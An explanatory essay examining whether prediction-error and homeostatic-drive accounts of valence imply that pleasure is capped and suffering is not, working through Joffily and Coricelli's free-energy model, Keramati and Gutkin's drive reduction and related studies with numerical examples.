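# Is pleasure bounded and suffering unbounded if feeling good is the reduction of prediction error?

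## The argument that pleasure has a limit and suffering has none

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. A warm bath has positive valence, a toothache has negative valence, and much of an ordinary day is close to neutral. Over the past fifteen years or so, several neuroscientists and philosophers have tried to explain valence with the idea that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. In their theories, a being feels good when the mismatch between its predictions and its inputs shrinks, and bad when the mismatch grows. Similar theories replace the mismatch with a bodily need. An "error-reduction account" here means any of these theories.

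These accounts seem to imply that pleasure has a limit and suffering has none, if pleasure is the shrinking of a mismatch and suffering is its growth. A mismatch can shrink only until none is left, but nothing obvious stops it from growing. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the mismatch is, and on whether the limit applies to a single moment or a whole life.

### A thirsty person drinks

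When someone goes an afternoon without water, the concentration of dissolved particles in their blood rises. According to *Oral Cooling and Carbonation Increase the Perception of Drinking and Thirst Quenching*, a rise of 1–2% is enough to cause thirst. The body works to hold this concentration at a set point. A prediction error is the mismatch between what a system predicts and what it receives, and Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, treat the gap between a set point and the level that bodily signals indicate as an error of this kind. Drinking closes the gap by returning the concentration to its set point.

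If the size of an error limits the pleasure of removing it, the relevant error is the one the brain registers, which can differ from the body's actual shortage of water. Thirst fades long before the body has absorbed the water. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) used sham drinking, which separates the intake of water from rehydration. Even without rehydration, drinking quieted thirst-promoting neurons for tens of minutes, in proportion to the amount drunk. The effect faded with repeated sham drinking, which indicates that the relief is a learned prediction of the state the body will soon be in. According to *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*, gargling also eases thirst in dehydrated people for about 15 minutes.

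Theorists measure mismatch in several ways. One is surprisal, the negative logarithm of an event's probability under a model. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) explain in *The free energy principle for action and perception* that surprisal is zero for an event that is certain under the model, large for an improbable one, and distinct from the feeling of surprise. With natural logarithms, an event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69, and a one-in-a-million event has a surprisal of 13.8.

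Surprisal is often too hard to calculate, because the calculation has to cover every possible cause of an input. Free energy can be calculated instead. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, write it as surprisal plus a term that measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes of its input are from the beliefs that the evidence supports. This term is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprisal. If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, minimising free energy amounts to minimising prediction error, with each error squared and weighted by precision.

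Precision is the confidence that a system assigns to a signal or belief, formally the inverse of its variance. Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* as "How much do I trust this information". *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) writes the prediction error as ε = o − g(μ), where o is the observation and g(μ) is the value that current beliefs μ predict, and multiplies this error by the precision Π.

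A made-up example shows how precision works. If the set point for the blood is 100 units and the sensed concentration is 102, the raw error is 2. In the squared form, ½Πε², a precision of 1 gives a weighted error of 2, and a precision of 4 gives a weighted error of 8. With the same blood concentration, the person whose brain gives the signal more weight has four times as much weighted error to remove.

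### Why feeling follows change

*Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (Van de Cruys, 2017) gives several reasons to tie valence to changes in error rather than to its level. A drop of water is worth more to a thirsty rat than to a sated one, so its value depends on how much error it removes. Habits constantly confirm predictions but give no great pleasure. A person can also enjoy a situation full of error while the error is falling, as when a puzzle starts to make sense. And changes in error tell an organism whether it is making progress. On this view, error is like the distance to a destination and valence is like the speed of approach, so any level of error can go with any valence. Joffily and Coricelli accept the consequence that constant free energy is neutral, even when surprisal is high.

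In *From Thirst to Satiety*, Becker, Flaisch and colleagues (2017) asked 24 people to go without fluids for seven hours, then gave each of them 50 sips of the same water, 10 ml at a time. After every sip, participants rated their thirst and the water's pleasantness on a scale from 1 to 7. Average thirst fell from 5.5 over the first ten sips to 2.3 over the last ten, and pleasantness fell from 5.8 to 3.0. This counts against a simple level theory, on which the last sips should be the best. But the participants rated the water, not how they felt overall. Thirst and pleasantness were also almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and thirst was both stronger and falling faster during the early sips, so the results don't show whether pleasantness followed the amount of thirst or the speed at which it was falling.

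### The argument in steps

With change in place of level, the asymmetry argument runs as follows.

1. Positive valence is a reduction of error, and negative valence is an increase.
2. Error cannot fall below a minimum.
3. So pleasure is at most the error already present, counted from that minimum.
4. Error can rise without limit.
5. So suffering has no limit.

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) is the nearest published statement of this argument, though it concerns a system's responsiveness rather than prediction error. Responsiveness falls to zero at death, and feeling good is sensing, through internal bodily signals, that it is rising on a logarithmic scale. In the simplest version of the model, a factor between 0 and 1 scales all activity according to the energy reserve. As an illustration of Balduzzi's formula, a body at half the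 maximum can gain at most ln 2, or 0.69, by eating, while a body at one hundredth of the maximum can gain 4.6. In both cases the possible loss, at death, is infinite. Balduzzi concludes that positive feeling is "bounded and scaled by need", and uses this to explain negativity bias, the tendency of bad events to weigh more than equally large good ones. However, positive feeling is bounded only because the factor levels off at 1, which Balduzzi describes as a modelling choice.

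The argument works only if Premise 1 is an identity, meaning that pleasure is falling error. If falling error merely caused pleasure, different brains might produce different amounts of pleasure from the same fall, so a limit on the fall would set no common limit on the feeling. Van de Cruys asserts the identity, holding that valence is the error dynamics themselves and nothing added to them. Even so, someone has to specify how much feeling one unit of error amounts to, and whether that amount is the same for every being.

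Premise 2 holds for separate outcomes, because no probability exceeds 1 and so no surprisal falls below 0. But a quantity like blood concentration varies continuously, and a continuous model assigns it a probability density, which can exceed 1. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) therefore treats surprisal as non-negative in continuous models only after rescaling. For a bell curve with precision Π, the lowest possible surprisal is ½ ln(2π/Π). That is 0.92 at a precision of 1, −1.38 at 100 and −3.69 at 10,000, and it keeps dropping as precision grows. Squared error still has a minimum of zero, but surprisal and free energy have a fixed minimum only if something also limits precision.

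### Four claims in one

"Pleasure has a limit and suffering has none" combines four claims, and the premises support some of them better than others. The example of the thirsty person with 2 units of error can show this if we assume that the minimum error is zero and that each unit of change in error counts as one unit of feeling.

**A cap on momentary pleasure** would limit how good a single instant or time step can feel. If time passes in steps, the cap holds because no step can remove more than the 2 units of error present. If time is continuous, valence is the rate at which error falls. Removing 2 units over ten seconds gives a valence of 0.2 per second, and removing them in a hundredth of a second gives 200 per second. So in continuous time the amount of error doesn't limit intensity, and a cap would have to come from a limit on how fast error can fall.

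**A cap on gross pleasure** would limit the total positive valence over a period, ignoring negative valence. This claim fails because thirst can return and be relieved again. A hundred drinks that each remove 2 units of error give 200 units of pleasure, and a longer life could include more. The initial error limits only the pleasure available before error next rises.

**A cap on net valence** would limit what remains after subtracting suffering from pleasure. The argument for this cap is strong, provided that a fall and a rise in error of equal size count equally. The hundred drinks give 200 units of pleasure, but thirst has to return 99 times between them, which adds 198 units of suffering, so the net is 2. The net is also 2 if thirst first climbs from 2 to 8 and then falls to 0, with 6 units of suffering and 8 of pleasure. However error moves in between, the net equals the error at the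 start minus the error at the end, so it can never exceed the error at the start.

**The claim that suffering has no cap** can also mean several things. Gross suffering has no cap, but neither does gross pleasure over enough cycles. The asymmetry is in net valence, which cannot exceed the starting error but has no lower limit, because the final error can be arbitrarily large. Momentary suffering can be capped even when total suffering is not. In Balduzzi's model, a reserve that leaks at a fixed rate produces negative valence that never exceeds that rate at any instant, but the total over time grows without limit as the reserve drains towards zero. And if constant error is neutral, as Joffily and Coricelli hold, suffering lasts only while the error is rising, however large it already is.

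### A bound in a formula and a bound in a real system

Conclusion 5 does not follow from premise 4 by mathematics alone. A formula has no upper bound if, for any number, some input gives a larger result. Surprisal has no upper bound because −ln p grows without end as p approaches zero. But a real system is unbounded only if it can reach those inputs and register them. The thirsty person cannot, because they would die at some finite squared error, even though the formula would give larger values for more concentrated blood.

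The smallest positive number that the standard 64-bit format stores at full precision is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, so a program that stores probabilities this way has a maximum surprisal of about 708. A program that stores the logarithms directly has a much higher limit. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) similarly contrasts artificial agents that learn from reward with animal brains. The error signal in the agents' algorithm can be any size, positive or negative, but a neuron's firing rate can't be negative, so brains presumably need a second signal for strongly negative errors. Neurons also have a maximum firing rate, which changing the equations would not remove.

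If a formula caps a quantity, the cap applies to every system that follows the formula, but the lack of a cap doesn't show that any particular brain or computer has no limit. So, at least for beings that fit the model, present evidence better supports the claim that net valence cannot exceed the starting error than the claim that suffering has no limit.

The cap on pleasure also depends on how much prediction error a being starts with. A being with 2 units of error can gain at most 2, and a being with 2 million units can gain at most 2 million. No single limit covers every starting point, so the formula doesn't confine pleasure to near the human range.

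A cap on pleasure might limit the gains of digital super-beneficiaries, proposed digital minds that would get far more well-being from given resources than a human would. If only pleasure is capped, neuroscience would seem to support negative-leaning ethics, the views that give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. Published accounts variously identify positive valence with falling free energy, relief of bodily need, better progress than expected, or growing confidence in one's plans, and a cap that holds in one may fail in another. The argument can also be checked against human experience, which includes pleasures that seem to need no prior deficit and pain so severe that it is hard to imagine worse.

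## Valence as the rate at which free energy falls

The asymmetry argument is easiest to test on a model where valence is the change in a single number. Joffily and Coricelli proposed one in 2013 to reconcile the claim that living things must minimise free energy with the everyday observation that people approach pleasure and avoid pain. They defined valence at time t as −F′(t), the rate at which free energy F is falling. Free energy is measured in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. Valence is +3 when free energy falls by 3 nats per second and −3 when it rises at that rate.

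To tell emotions apart, they add the second derivative, F″(t), which measures how the rate itself is changing.

| Emotion | Valence | F′ | F″ | Free energy is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | positive | negative | negative | falling faster and faster |
| Happiness | positive | negative | positive | falling more and more slowly |
| Fear | negative | positive | positive | rising faster and faster |
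| Unhappiness | negative | positive | negative | rising more and more slowly |
| Relief | positive | just below zero | negative | turning from a rise to a fall |
| Disappointment | negative | just above zero | positive | turning from a fall to a rise |
| Surprise | neutral | zero | zero | constant, at any level |

Valence depends only on F′, so hope and happiness can be equally pleasant. The table also fixes the order in which emotions can occur. When free energy rises smoothly from a low point and falls again, the agent goes through fear, unhappiness, relief, hope and happiness, and then disappointment if free energy starts to rise again. An agent must pass through relief to get from a negative emotion to a positive one.

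### Steady states and moods

Because constant free energy is neutral at any level, someone whose expectations have been failing equally badly for a month has the same valence as someone whose expectations keep coming true. Balduzzi accepts that a system holding steady close to death is also neutral. He says that pain persisting while the signals behind it stay constant would count against this, but argues that those signals may be changing even when pain seems steady. Weak continuous pain tends to fade, and stronger continuous pain tends to intensify as the pain pathway becomes more sensitive.

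Long-lasting good and bad moods are a harder case, and Joffily and Coricelli handle them with a separate parameter, τ, which they describe as a lasting valenced level with no clear object. It affects how an agent learns, but it does not come from F′, and it can stay positive or negative while free energy is constant. If a good mood counts as positive valence in its own right, no limit on free energy will limit how much of it a being can accumulate. *How mood tunes prediction* instead ties a person's overall sense of how things are going to expected changes in free energy, so a steady good mood would need a steady expectation of improvement.

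### What the simulation tested

In Joffily and Coricelli's model, valence also sets the speed of learning. When free energy is rising, the agent's predictions are failing and the world has probably changed, so the agent becomes less certain of its beliefs and gives new evidence more weight. When free energy is falling, it becomes more certain and learns more slowly. Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) mistakenly reverse this effect when they summarise it in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion*, describing happiness as speeding up learning.

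In the simulation, two agents watched a slot machine pay out $1 or $0 320 times. The chance of a win was 50% for the first 100 outcomes, then switched between 90% and 10% every 20 outcomes. The last 100 outcomes repeated the original sequence. One agent kept an explicit estimate of how changeable the machine was, and the other used its own valence instead. With valence and mood switched off, the second agent settled on an estimate of 50% and missed every switch. With both on, it followed the switches much as the first agent did, while representing two hidden quantities instead of three.

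The results also give some support to the emotion labels. Over 100 runs, the agent's uncertainty in the volatile stage averaged 1.07 after hope or fear and 0.69 after happiness or unhappiness. The definitions of these emotions did not require this difference, but it fits the fact that people hope for and fear things they are unsure of.

So −F′ is a useful signal for a learner, but the simulation involved no people, so it can't show whether −F′ is what people feel. Joffily and Coricelli proposed comparing changes in the brain's error signals with reports of feeling. Some later applications have simply assumed that −F′ corresponds to feeling. In *Free Energy-Based Modeling of Emotional Dynamics in Video Advertisements*, Ushio, Onishi and Yanagisawa (2026) computed the "pleasantness" of 1,059 food adverts from their content alone, without viewer ratings.

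### Adding valence up over time

The definition settles what valence must add up to, although Joffily and Coricelli do not work out the total. Adding up a rate of change over a period gives the overall change, so from time 0 to time T

net valence = ∫ −F′(t) dt = F(0) − F(T).

In discrete time, valence at each step is the previous free energy minus the present one. The sum over all steps is (F₀ − F₁) + (F₁ − F₂) + … + (Fₙ₋₁ − Fₙ). The intermediate values cancel, leaving F₀ − Fₙ, so net valence can't exceed the starting free energy minus the minimum free energy.

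Take a made-up agent whose free energy goes 2, 8, 1, 5, 1 nats.

| Free energy | Valence of the step | Net valence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → 8 | −6 | −6 |
| 8 → 1 | +7 | +1 |
| 1 → 5 | −4 | −3 |
| 5 → 1 | +4 | +1 |

Gross pleasure is 11, gross displeasure is 10, and the net is +1. If the minimum free energy is zero, this agent's net could not have exceeded +2 at any point, and it would have reached +2 only when free energy was 0.

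Gross pleasure has no such limit, because it grows with every further cycle. If V is the sum of all rises and falls in free energy, gross pleasure is ½(V + F(0) − F(T)) and gross displeasure is ½(V − F(0) + F(T)). In the example, V is 21, which gives 11 and 10. Beyond the initial free energy F(0), each extra nat of pleasure requires a nat of displeasure, so over a long life the ratio of the two totals approaches one.

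The gross totals also depend on how finely time is divided. An observer who checked the agent only at the start, middle and end would record 2, 1 and 1 nats, and conclude that it had 1 nat of pleasure and no displeasure. Net valence is +1 however time is divided, but gross pleasure has no definite value until a theory specifies the shortest interval over which feeling can change.

### Making error in order to remove it

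People seem to seek out errors they can then remove. Joffily and Coricelli give the example of magic tricks and jokes, in which something first seems to violate expectations, and the pleasure is greatest when the audience understands it. Their slot machine produces the same pattern. An agent that has correctly learned a 90% chance of winning has an average surprisal of 0.33 nats per outcome. When the odds reverse, this jumps to 2.08, and relearning brings it back to 0.33. If average surprisal stands in for free energy and the agent relearns fully each time, the five reversals within the volatile stage add 8.8 nats of displeasure and 8.8 nats of pleasure, which cancel out.

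Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020), in *Tracking Emotions*, built a simulated robot that learns to aim a camera. It records its prediction errors for each goal and favours goals where error is falling steeply, so in effect it seeks out new errors that it can reduce.

For a robot like this, whether net valence is capped depends on whether taking on a new goal counts as a rise in free energy. Suppose each new goal adds 5 nats of error. If that counts as a rise, the robot first gets 5 nats of displeasure, and its net valence stays capped. If the record instead restarts with each goal, the robot gets 5 nats of pleasure per goal with no displeasure to offset it, and its net valence can grow without limit. The definition −F′ implies the capped version, because any rise in free energy counts, whatever caused it.

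A source of prediction error also eventually stops producing error as it becomes familiar. Ushio and colleagues simulated repeated viewings of the same advert, updated the model each time, and treated the decline in its response as habituation. An agent therefore needs new sources of error to keep gross pleasure high.

### When rises and falls count differently

The cancellation depends on counting each nat of rise the same as each nat of fall. If rises count double, the path 2, 8, 1, 5, 1 has a net of −9, and every further trip from 1 to 5 and back lowers the net by another 4. If rises count half, the net is +6 and every further trip adds 2, without limit. Joffily and Coricelli weight the two equally by definition and give no separate evidence that people weight them equally.

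It also depends on the agent feeling every change. If valence is just −F′, the agent always does, because valence is the change itself, whether or not the agent notices or represents it. In Balduzzi's model, by contrast, an agent feels a change only if it arrives through internal signals. In one experiment, he cut a simulated body off from its energy supply and froze the signal of its energy reserve. The reserve ran down exactly as before, but valence stayed at zero.

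The same condition, applied to free energy, would allow net valence to exceed the cap. Free energy might climb from 1 to 5 nats during dreamless sleep, when the sleeper feels nothing, and fall back to 1 over breakfast. Each day would then add 4 nats of felt pleasure and no felt displeasure, so net valence would keep rising over a longer life. If rises were felt and falls were not, suffering would accumulate in the same way. The cap on net valence therefore depends on the claim that all changes in error are felt.

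### How good a single moment can be

In continuous time, momentary pleasure depends on how fast error falls, not on the amount of error, as with the thirsty person. A rise in error makes a moment as bad as an equally fast fall would make it good, so the starting error creates no asymmetry between the best moment and the worst one.

A small program illustrates how much valence can depend on the speed of a belief update. In Heins's *Computing the variational free energy in categorical models*, an agent makes an observation that could have come from either of two hidden states. The agent initially considers the states equally likely, but one produces this observation 80% of the time and the other only 20%. Its free energy is 0.916 nats before it updates its beliefs and 0.693 nats once it correctly assigns 80% probability to the first state, a fall of 0.223 nats.

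Heins's program approaches the correct belief gradually, with a learning rate of 0.1. If each iteration counts as a moment, the formula gives a valence of about 0.046 for the first and less for each one after it. With a learning rate of 1, the program would reach the correct belief in a single iteration, with a valence of 0.223. The final beliefs and total valence are the same either way, but the highest valence in any one moment is about five times as large at the faster rate.

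Joffily and Coricelli's simulation runs in fixed steps, one per outcome, so it has a cap on momentary pleasure that their general definition lacks. But the cap depends on how high free energy is before each step. The made-up agent's best step lowered its free energy by 7 nats, which was possible only because the previous step had raised it to 8.

### How low free energy can go

Net valence is capped only if free energy has a minimum. It has one in Joffily and Coricelli's slot machine, because the two payouts are discrete outcomes, and the surprisal of a discrete outcome is never negative.

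The lowest free energy an agent can reach is often above zero. In Heins's example it is 0.693 nats, the surprisal of an observation that the agent gave a probability of one half. Better inference cannot reduce it further, but learning or action could. If the agent learned to expect the first state 80% of the time, the observation would have a probability of 0.68 and a surprisal of 0.39 nats. The agent could also act to bring about a more predictable observation. But an accurate agent in front of a fair slot machine gets 0.69 nats from every outcome, however well it reasons. Irreducible chance therefore makes the cap on net valence tighter than the formula alone suggests.

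Continuous models have no such floor. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, which is a precision of 100, allows a surprisal of −1.38. The negative sign doesn't matter in itself. Measuring the same quantity in millimetres instead of metres adds 6.9 nats to every value, which makes this surprisal positive but doesn't change the differences that make up valence.

The main problem is that surprisal has no lower bound. Each time σ halves, the lowest possible surprisal drops by another 0.69 nats. An agent that could keep sharpening its predictions forever would therefore gain positive valence without limit, and without ever needing a rise in error. This version of the model thus removes the cap on net valence.

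Two things would stop a real agent from doing this. The first is noise. Higher precision lowers surprisal only if the predictions are accurate enough, because precision also multiplies the remaining error. For a typical error of size ε, the best precision gives a surprisal of 1.42 + ln ε, which falls without limit only if ε approaches zero. Noise in the world and in the senses keeps ε above zero.

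The other is resolution. A sensor that records to the nearest 0.01 produces discrete readings, and the probability of each is roughly the density times 0.01. This adds 4.6 nats to the surprisal, so the minimum for σ = 0.1 rises from −1.38 to 3.22. As σ shrinks further, the surprisal of the most likely reading approaches zero but cannot fall below it. Real sensors therefore restore the floor, though its distance from the starting point depends on their resolution. A sensor with a hundred times the resolution allows another 4.6 nats of improvement.

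### How high free energy can go

Surprisal has no maximum in general, but a particular model can set one. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of seeing an elephant in an office. Suppose an agent reserves a thousandth of its probability for odd events and spreads it evenly over a thousand of them, including seeing an elephant. Each then has a probability of one in a million, and no event can have a surprisal above 13.8 nats.

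If the agent also infers causes accurately, so that free energy equals surprisal, valence has limits in both directions. Here the minimum is taken to be zero. In fixed time steps, the best possible moment is a drop from 13.8 nats to 0 and the worst is a jump from 0 to 13.8, so the limits on pleasure and suffering are equal. The limits on net valence depend on where the agent starts. They are +2 and −11.8 for an agent that starts at 2 nats, and +10 and −3.8 for one that starts at 10.

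Bad inference can push free energy above surprisal. In Heins's example, an agent that became certain of the less likely cause would have a free energy of 2.30 nats, although the observation's surprisal is 0.69. Free energy has an upper limit only if the model gives every combination of cause and observation some minimum probability. The smallest in this example is 0.1, so the limit is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats.

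Programmers already build in ceilings for practical reasons. *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, by Smith, Friston and Whyte, uses a logarithm function that first adds e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million, to each probability, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. No term that goes through this function can exceed 16 nats. One of the scripts adds 0.01 instead, which lowers the maximum to 4.6 nats.

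Such a ceiling can also help an agent choose. Another script scores two plans by how far their likely outcomes are from the ones the agent prefers, so a lower score is better. One outcome has a preferred probability of zero and occurs 18% of the time under the first plan and 50% under the second. With exact logarithms, both plans would be infinitely bad, and the agent would have no reason to pick the better one. With the small number added, the plans score about 2.4 and 7.3, so the agent can tell that the first is better. An animal that often has to choose among bad options would benefit in the same way, which is a weak reason to expect ceilings in evolved brains too.

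For continuous quantities, the ceiling on surprisal depends on the shape of the agent's probability distribution. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an input 10 units from the expected value has a surprisal of 51 nats, and one 100 units away has a surprisal of about 5,000. A Cauchy distribution of the same scale, which has much thicker tails, gives 5.8 and 10.4. Surprisal has no mathematical maximum under either distribution, but an agent with the Cauchy model would need an input about 64 billion units away to reach 51 nats, and its senses would saturate long before that. The same disaster could therefore raise two agents' free energy by vastly different amounts, only because one agent's model gave extreme inputs a higher probability.

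### Opposite valences at the same time

Surprises can be delightful and expected events can be dreadful, which is an obvious objection to the whole approach. Joffily and Coricelli reply that the brain's model has several levels, from raw sensation up to abstract beliefs, and that each level i has its own free energy Fᵢ and its own valence −Fᵢ′. When an old friend who moved away years ago turns up at the door, free energy rises at the levels that track where people are but falls at higher levels that encode the expectation of being close to loved ones. The reverse happens when a pedestrian sees a cyclist coming straight at them. The bicycle's motion is physically predictable, which is pleasant at one level, but it violates the higher-level expectation of walking down the street unharmed.

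This lets the model plausibly explain mixed feelings but also makes it harder to refute, since a theorist can nearly always find some level where error changed in the direction the model predicts. Joffily and Coricelli acknowledge this problem and reply that a test has to specify the levels and their contents in advance. They also suspect that felt valence depends more on the higher levels and felt surprise more on the lower ones.

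Total pleasure and total displeasure depend on whether opposite changes at different levels cancel before they are counted. Suppose the friend's arrival raises free energy by 4 nats at the physical level and lowers it by 6 at the personal level. If the levels merge into one feeling, the totals are 2 of pleasure and 0 of displeasure. If they stay separate, the totals are 6 and 4. Net valence is +2 in both cases. Balduzzi favours separate feelings in his own model, where positive and negative terms occur together without blending into a midpoint.

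Net valence is still capped when there are several levels, as long as each level's weight stays constant. Each level's total depends only on its free energy at the start and end, and the overall cap is the weighted sum of the levels' caps. The cap can fail if the weights change. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (2025) lists the derivative of free energy as one of several existing models of valence, and develops an alternative that weights an error about oneself in proportion to its relevance to the self. That relevance can vary from moment to moment. If similar weights applied to −F′, a level's free energy could fall by 4 nats while its weight was 1 and rise by 4 while its weight was ¼, leaving a net valence of +3 with free energy back where it began. An agent could repeat this indefinitely, and so gain net valence without limit, by caring more about each thing while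 it improved than while it got worse.

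## Pleasure as relief of bodily need

Bodily need is at its minimum when the body is at its set points for water, sugar and temperature. No need is then left to relieve, so if pleasure is relief, it should stop at that point. In a continuous model, by contrast, free energy may have no minimum, in which case net valence has no upper limit.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give this idea a precise form. They describe the body with one number hᵢ for each regulated variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, and write hᵢ* for its set point. Drive combines the gaps between the two:

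D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The parameters m and n determine how strongly a gap of a given size motivates the animal. If both are 2, drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. The reward of an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so an outcome that increases drive is a punishment.

Keramati and Gutkin use "reward" to mean what reinforces behaviour, which need not be a feeling. Balduzzi includes their model among the accounts that identify valence with a rate of change. On that reading, a fall in drive is pleasure and a rise is displeasure.

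The model matches animal behaviour only if n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the deficit. Someone 10 units short of water gets a reward of 19 from drinking one unit (100 − 81), while someone 2 units short gets only 3. At the set point, the same drink gives −1 because it overshoots. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) likewise gives food a negative reward for an animal that is already full.

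Needs also interfere with each other. Drinking 2 units is worth 4 to someone who is 2 units short of water and not hungry. If the same person is also 3 units short of food, the drink is worth only 0.85, because hunger accounts for most of the drive. Eating then gives the remaining 9. The total equals the starting drive of 9.85 in either order.

Squaring the deficit makes a loss count for more than an equal gain. From a deficit of 5, for example, gaining one unit gives +9 and losing one gives −11. But this difference can't build up over repeated losses and recoveries, because regaining the lost unit gives +11.

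### Getting thirsty on purpose

If pleasure is relief, an agent would gain nothing by creating needs in order to relieve them. Without discounting, the rises and falls in drive cancel, just as they do for free energy. Keramati and Gutkin show that with discounting the agent would lose.

Discounting means valuing a reward less the later it comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's present value by 10%. Suppose an agent at its set point raises its drive by 10 and removes the whole increase one step later. It gets −10 now and +10 on the next step. The later reward is worth +9 now, so the total is −1.

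The general proof only regroups terms. If γ is the discount factor and D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the successive levels of drive, the discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The last bracket is the discounted sum of deviations from the set point. Since D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, the behaviour that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted deviation. In the example, D₀ is 0, D₁ is 10 and every later level is 0, so the formula gives −0.1 × 10, or −1. Drive is never negative, so the total discounted reward can't exceed the starting drive either.

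Creating a need can still benefit an animal if it prevents a larger one. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which animals got a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Yoshida and colleagues describe fever similarly, as a temporary deviation in temperature that helps return the immune system to normal.

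A made-up example shows the benefit. Drive is again the square of the deviation, and the discount factor is 0.9. An animal that does nothing stays at its set point for one step, falls 4 degrees below it on the next because of the injection, and then recovers, for a discounted total of −1.44. An animal that first warms itself by 2 degrees falls to only 2 degrees below the set point before recovering, for a total of −0.76.

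Without discounting, both totals are zero, even though one animal got twice as cold as the other. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount, since otherwise an animal could treat any deviation as harmless as long as it planned to correct it later. But their argument is about how to choose, and it gives no reason to think that a later pleasure contributes less to a life. The undiscounted total therefore remains the natural measure of net valence.

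Artificial agents sometimes fall into cycles of need and relief even when the net result is negative. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained simulated agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had three needs that grew over time, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. When the needs grew quickly, some agents learned to keep dropping the key and picking it up again. This relieved one need repeatedly while the other two rose to their maximum. In a test of nine such agents, the discounted total averaged −0.94 despite the frequent relief.

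### More to gain or more to lose

Physiological variables have finite ranges. Blood sugar can't fall below zero, and Keramati and Gutkin note that an animal can't recover once its body temperature passes 45°C. If its set point is 37°C, it can survive a rise of at most 8 degrees. Drive therefore has a maximum in any living body, although the formula for drive has no upper limit.

Metoyer built such a maximum into the agents. Each need runs from 0 to 1, and drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it can't exceed 3. Every need starts at 0.5, which makes the starting drive 0.75. Metoyer proved that an agent can't gain more than this 0.75 from relieving needs in one attempt at the task, however it behaves. Other starting points have other limits, which can be found by subtraction if there is no discounting.

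| Each need starts at | Starting drive | Most the agent can gain | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.71 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In this model, an agent that starts at the set point can only have negative or zero net valence, while one that starts at the deepest deprivation can only have positive or zero. Any asymmetry between pleasure and suffering therefore comes from where the agent starts, and it can favour either one.

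An animal that regulates itself well stays near its set point, where its state can worsen more than it can improve. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set point, and each could move one unit up or down per step. At first they moved at random, so long runs in one direction were rare. Whenever an agent doubled back, it had already learned that moving away from the set point was punishing. The agents' average state converged on the set point, and no agent got more than 61 units away in 1,500 steps, although the formula set no limit on distance.

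Suppose someone starts at the set point, lives comfortably for eighty years and then dies of thirst. Their undiscounted net valence over the whole life is minus their drive at death, the same as if they had died of thirst in the first week. Few people would accept this as a measure of how well the two lives went. Either net valence isn't what matters in a life, or pleasure involves more than falling drive.

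The cap also applies only if the reward counts every change in drive. Metoyer's program reset every need to 0.5 before each new attempt at the task, and the reward didn't count this increase. Over a hundred attempts, an agent could collect up to 75 units of relief, compared with 0.75 in a single attempt of any length. This resembles a sleeper whose needs grow unfelt overnight, but a programmer can choose how often the reset happens.

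### The smell of orange syrup

The physiologist Michel Cabanac found that the body's state can change how pleasant the same stimulus is. *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* describes one of his experiments. Participants who had fasted smelled orange syrup repeatedly over an hour and kept rating it as pleasant. When the same people drank 100 grams of glucose dissolved in water, their ratings fell steeply over an hour. Boredom with the smell can't explain the fall, because the ratings didn't fall this way when they had only fasted. Cabanac found related effects for taste and temperature, and named the phenomenon alliesthesia, from the Greek for "changed sensation".

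This fits a theory in which pleasure depends on need. But smelling syrup doesn't relieve hunger, so if pleasure were an actual fall in need, the smell should have given none. There is also evidence that relief without taste is not very rewarding. In an earlier paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, Keramati and Gutkin cite a study in which rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but not for milk that went directly into their stomachs.

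To solve this, they propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much an outcome will reduce drive, and computes the reward from that estimate. Saccharin has no calories, and they explain its appeal by saying that the brain overestimates how much it will reduce drive.

This solution weakens the cap on net valence. Suppose an animal is 5 units short of sugar, each unit of deficit adds one unit of drive, and each sip of a sweetener tastes like one unit of sugar but contains none. Each sip gives one unit of pleasure and leaves the deficit at 5, so a hundred sips give 100 units of pleasure, twenty times the starting drive. Keramati and Gutkin's formula includes no displeasure to offset this when the expected sugar doesn't arrive. In practice, learning might stop the pleasure from accumulating, just as the relief from sham drinking fades with repetition.

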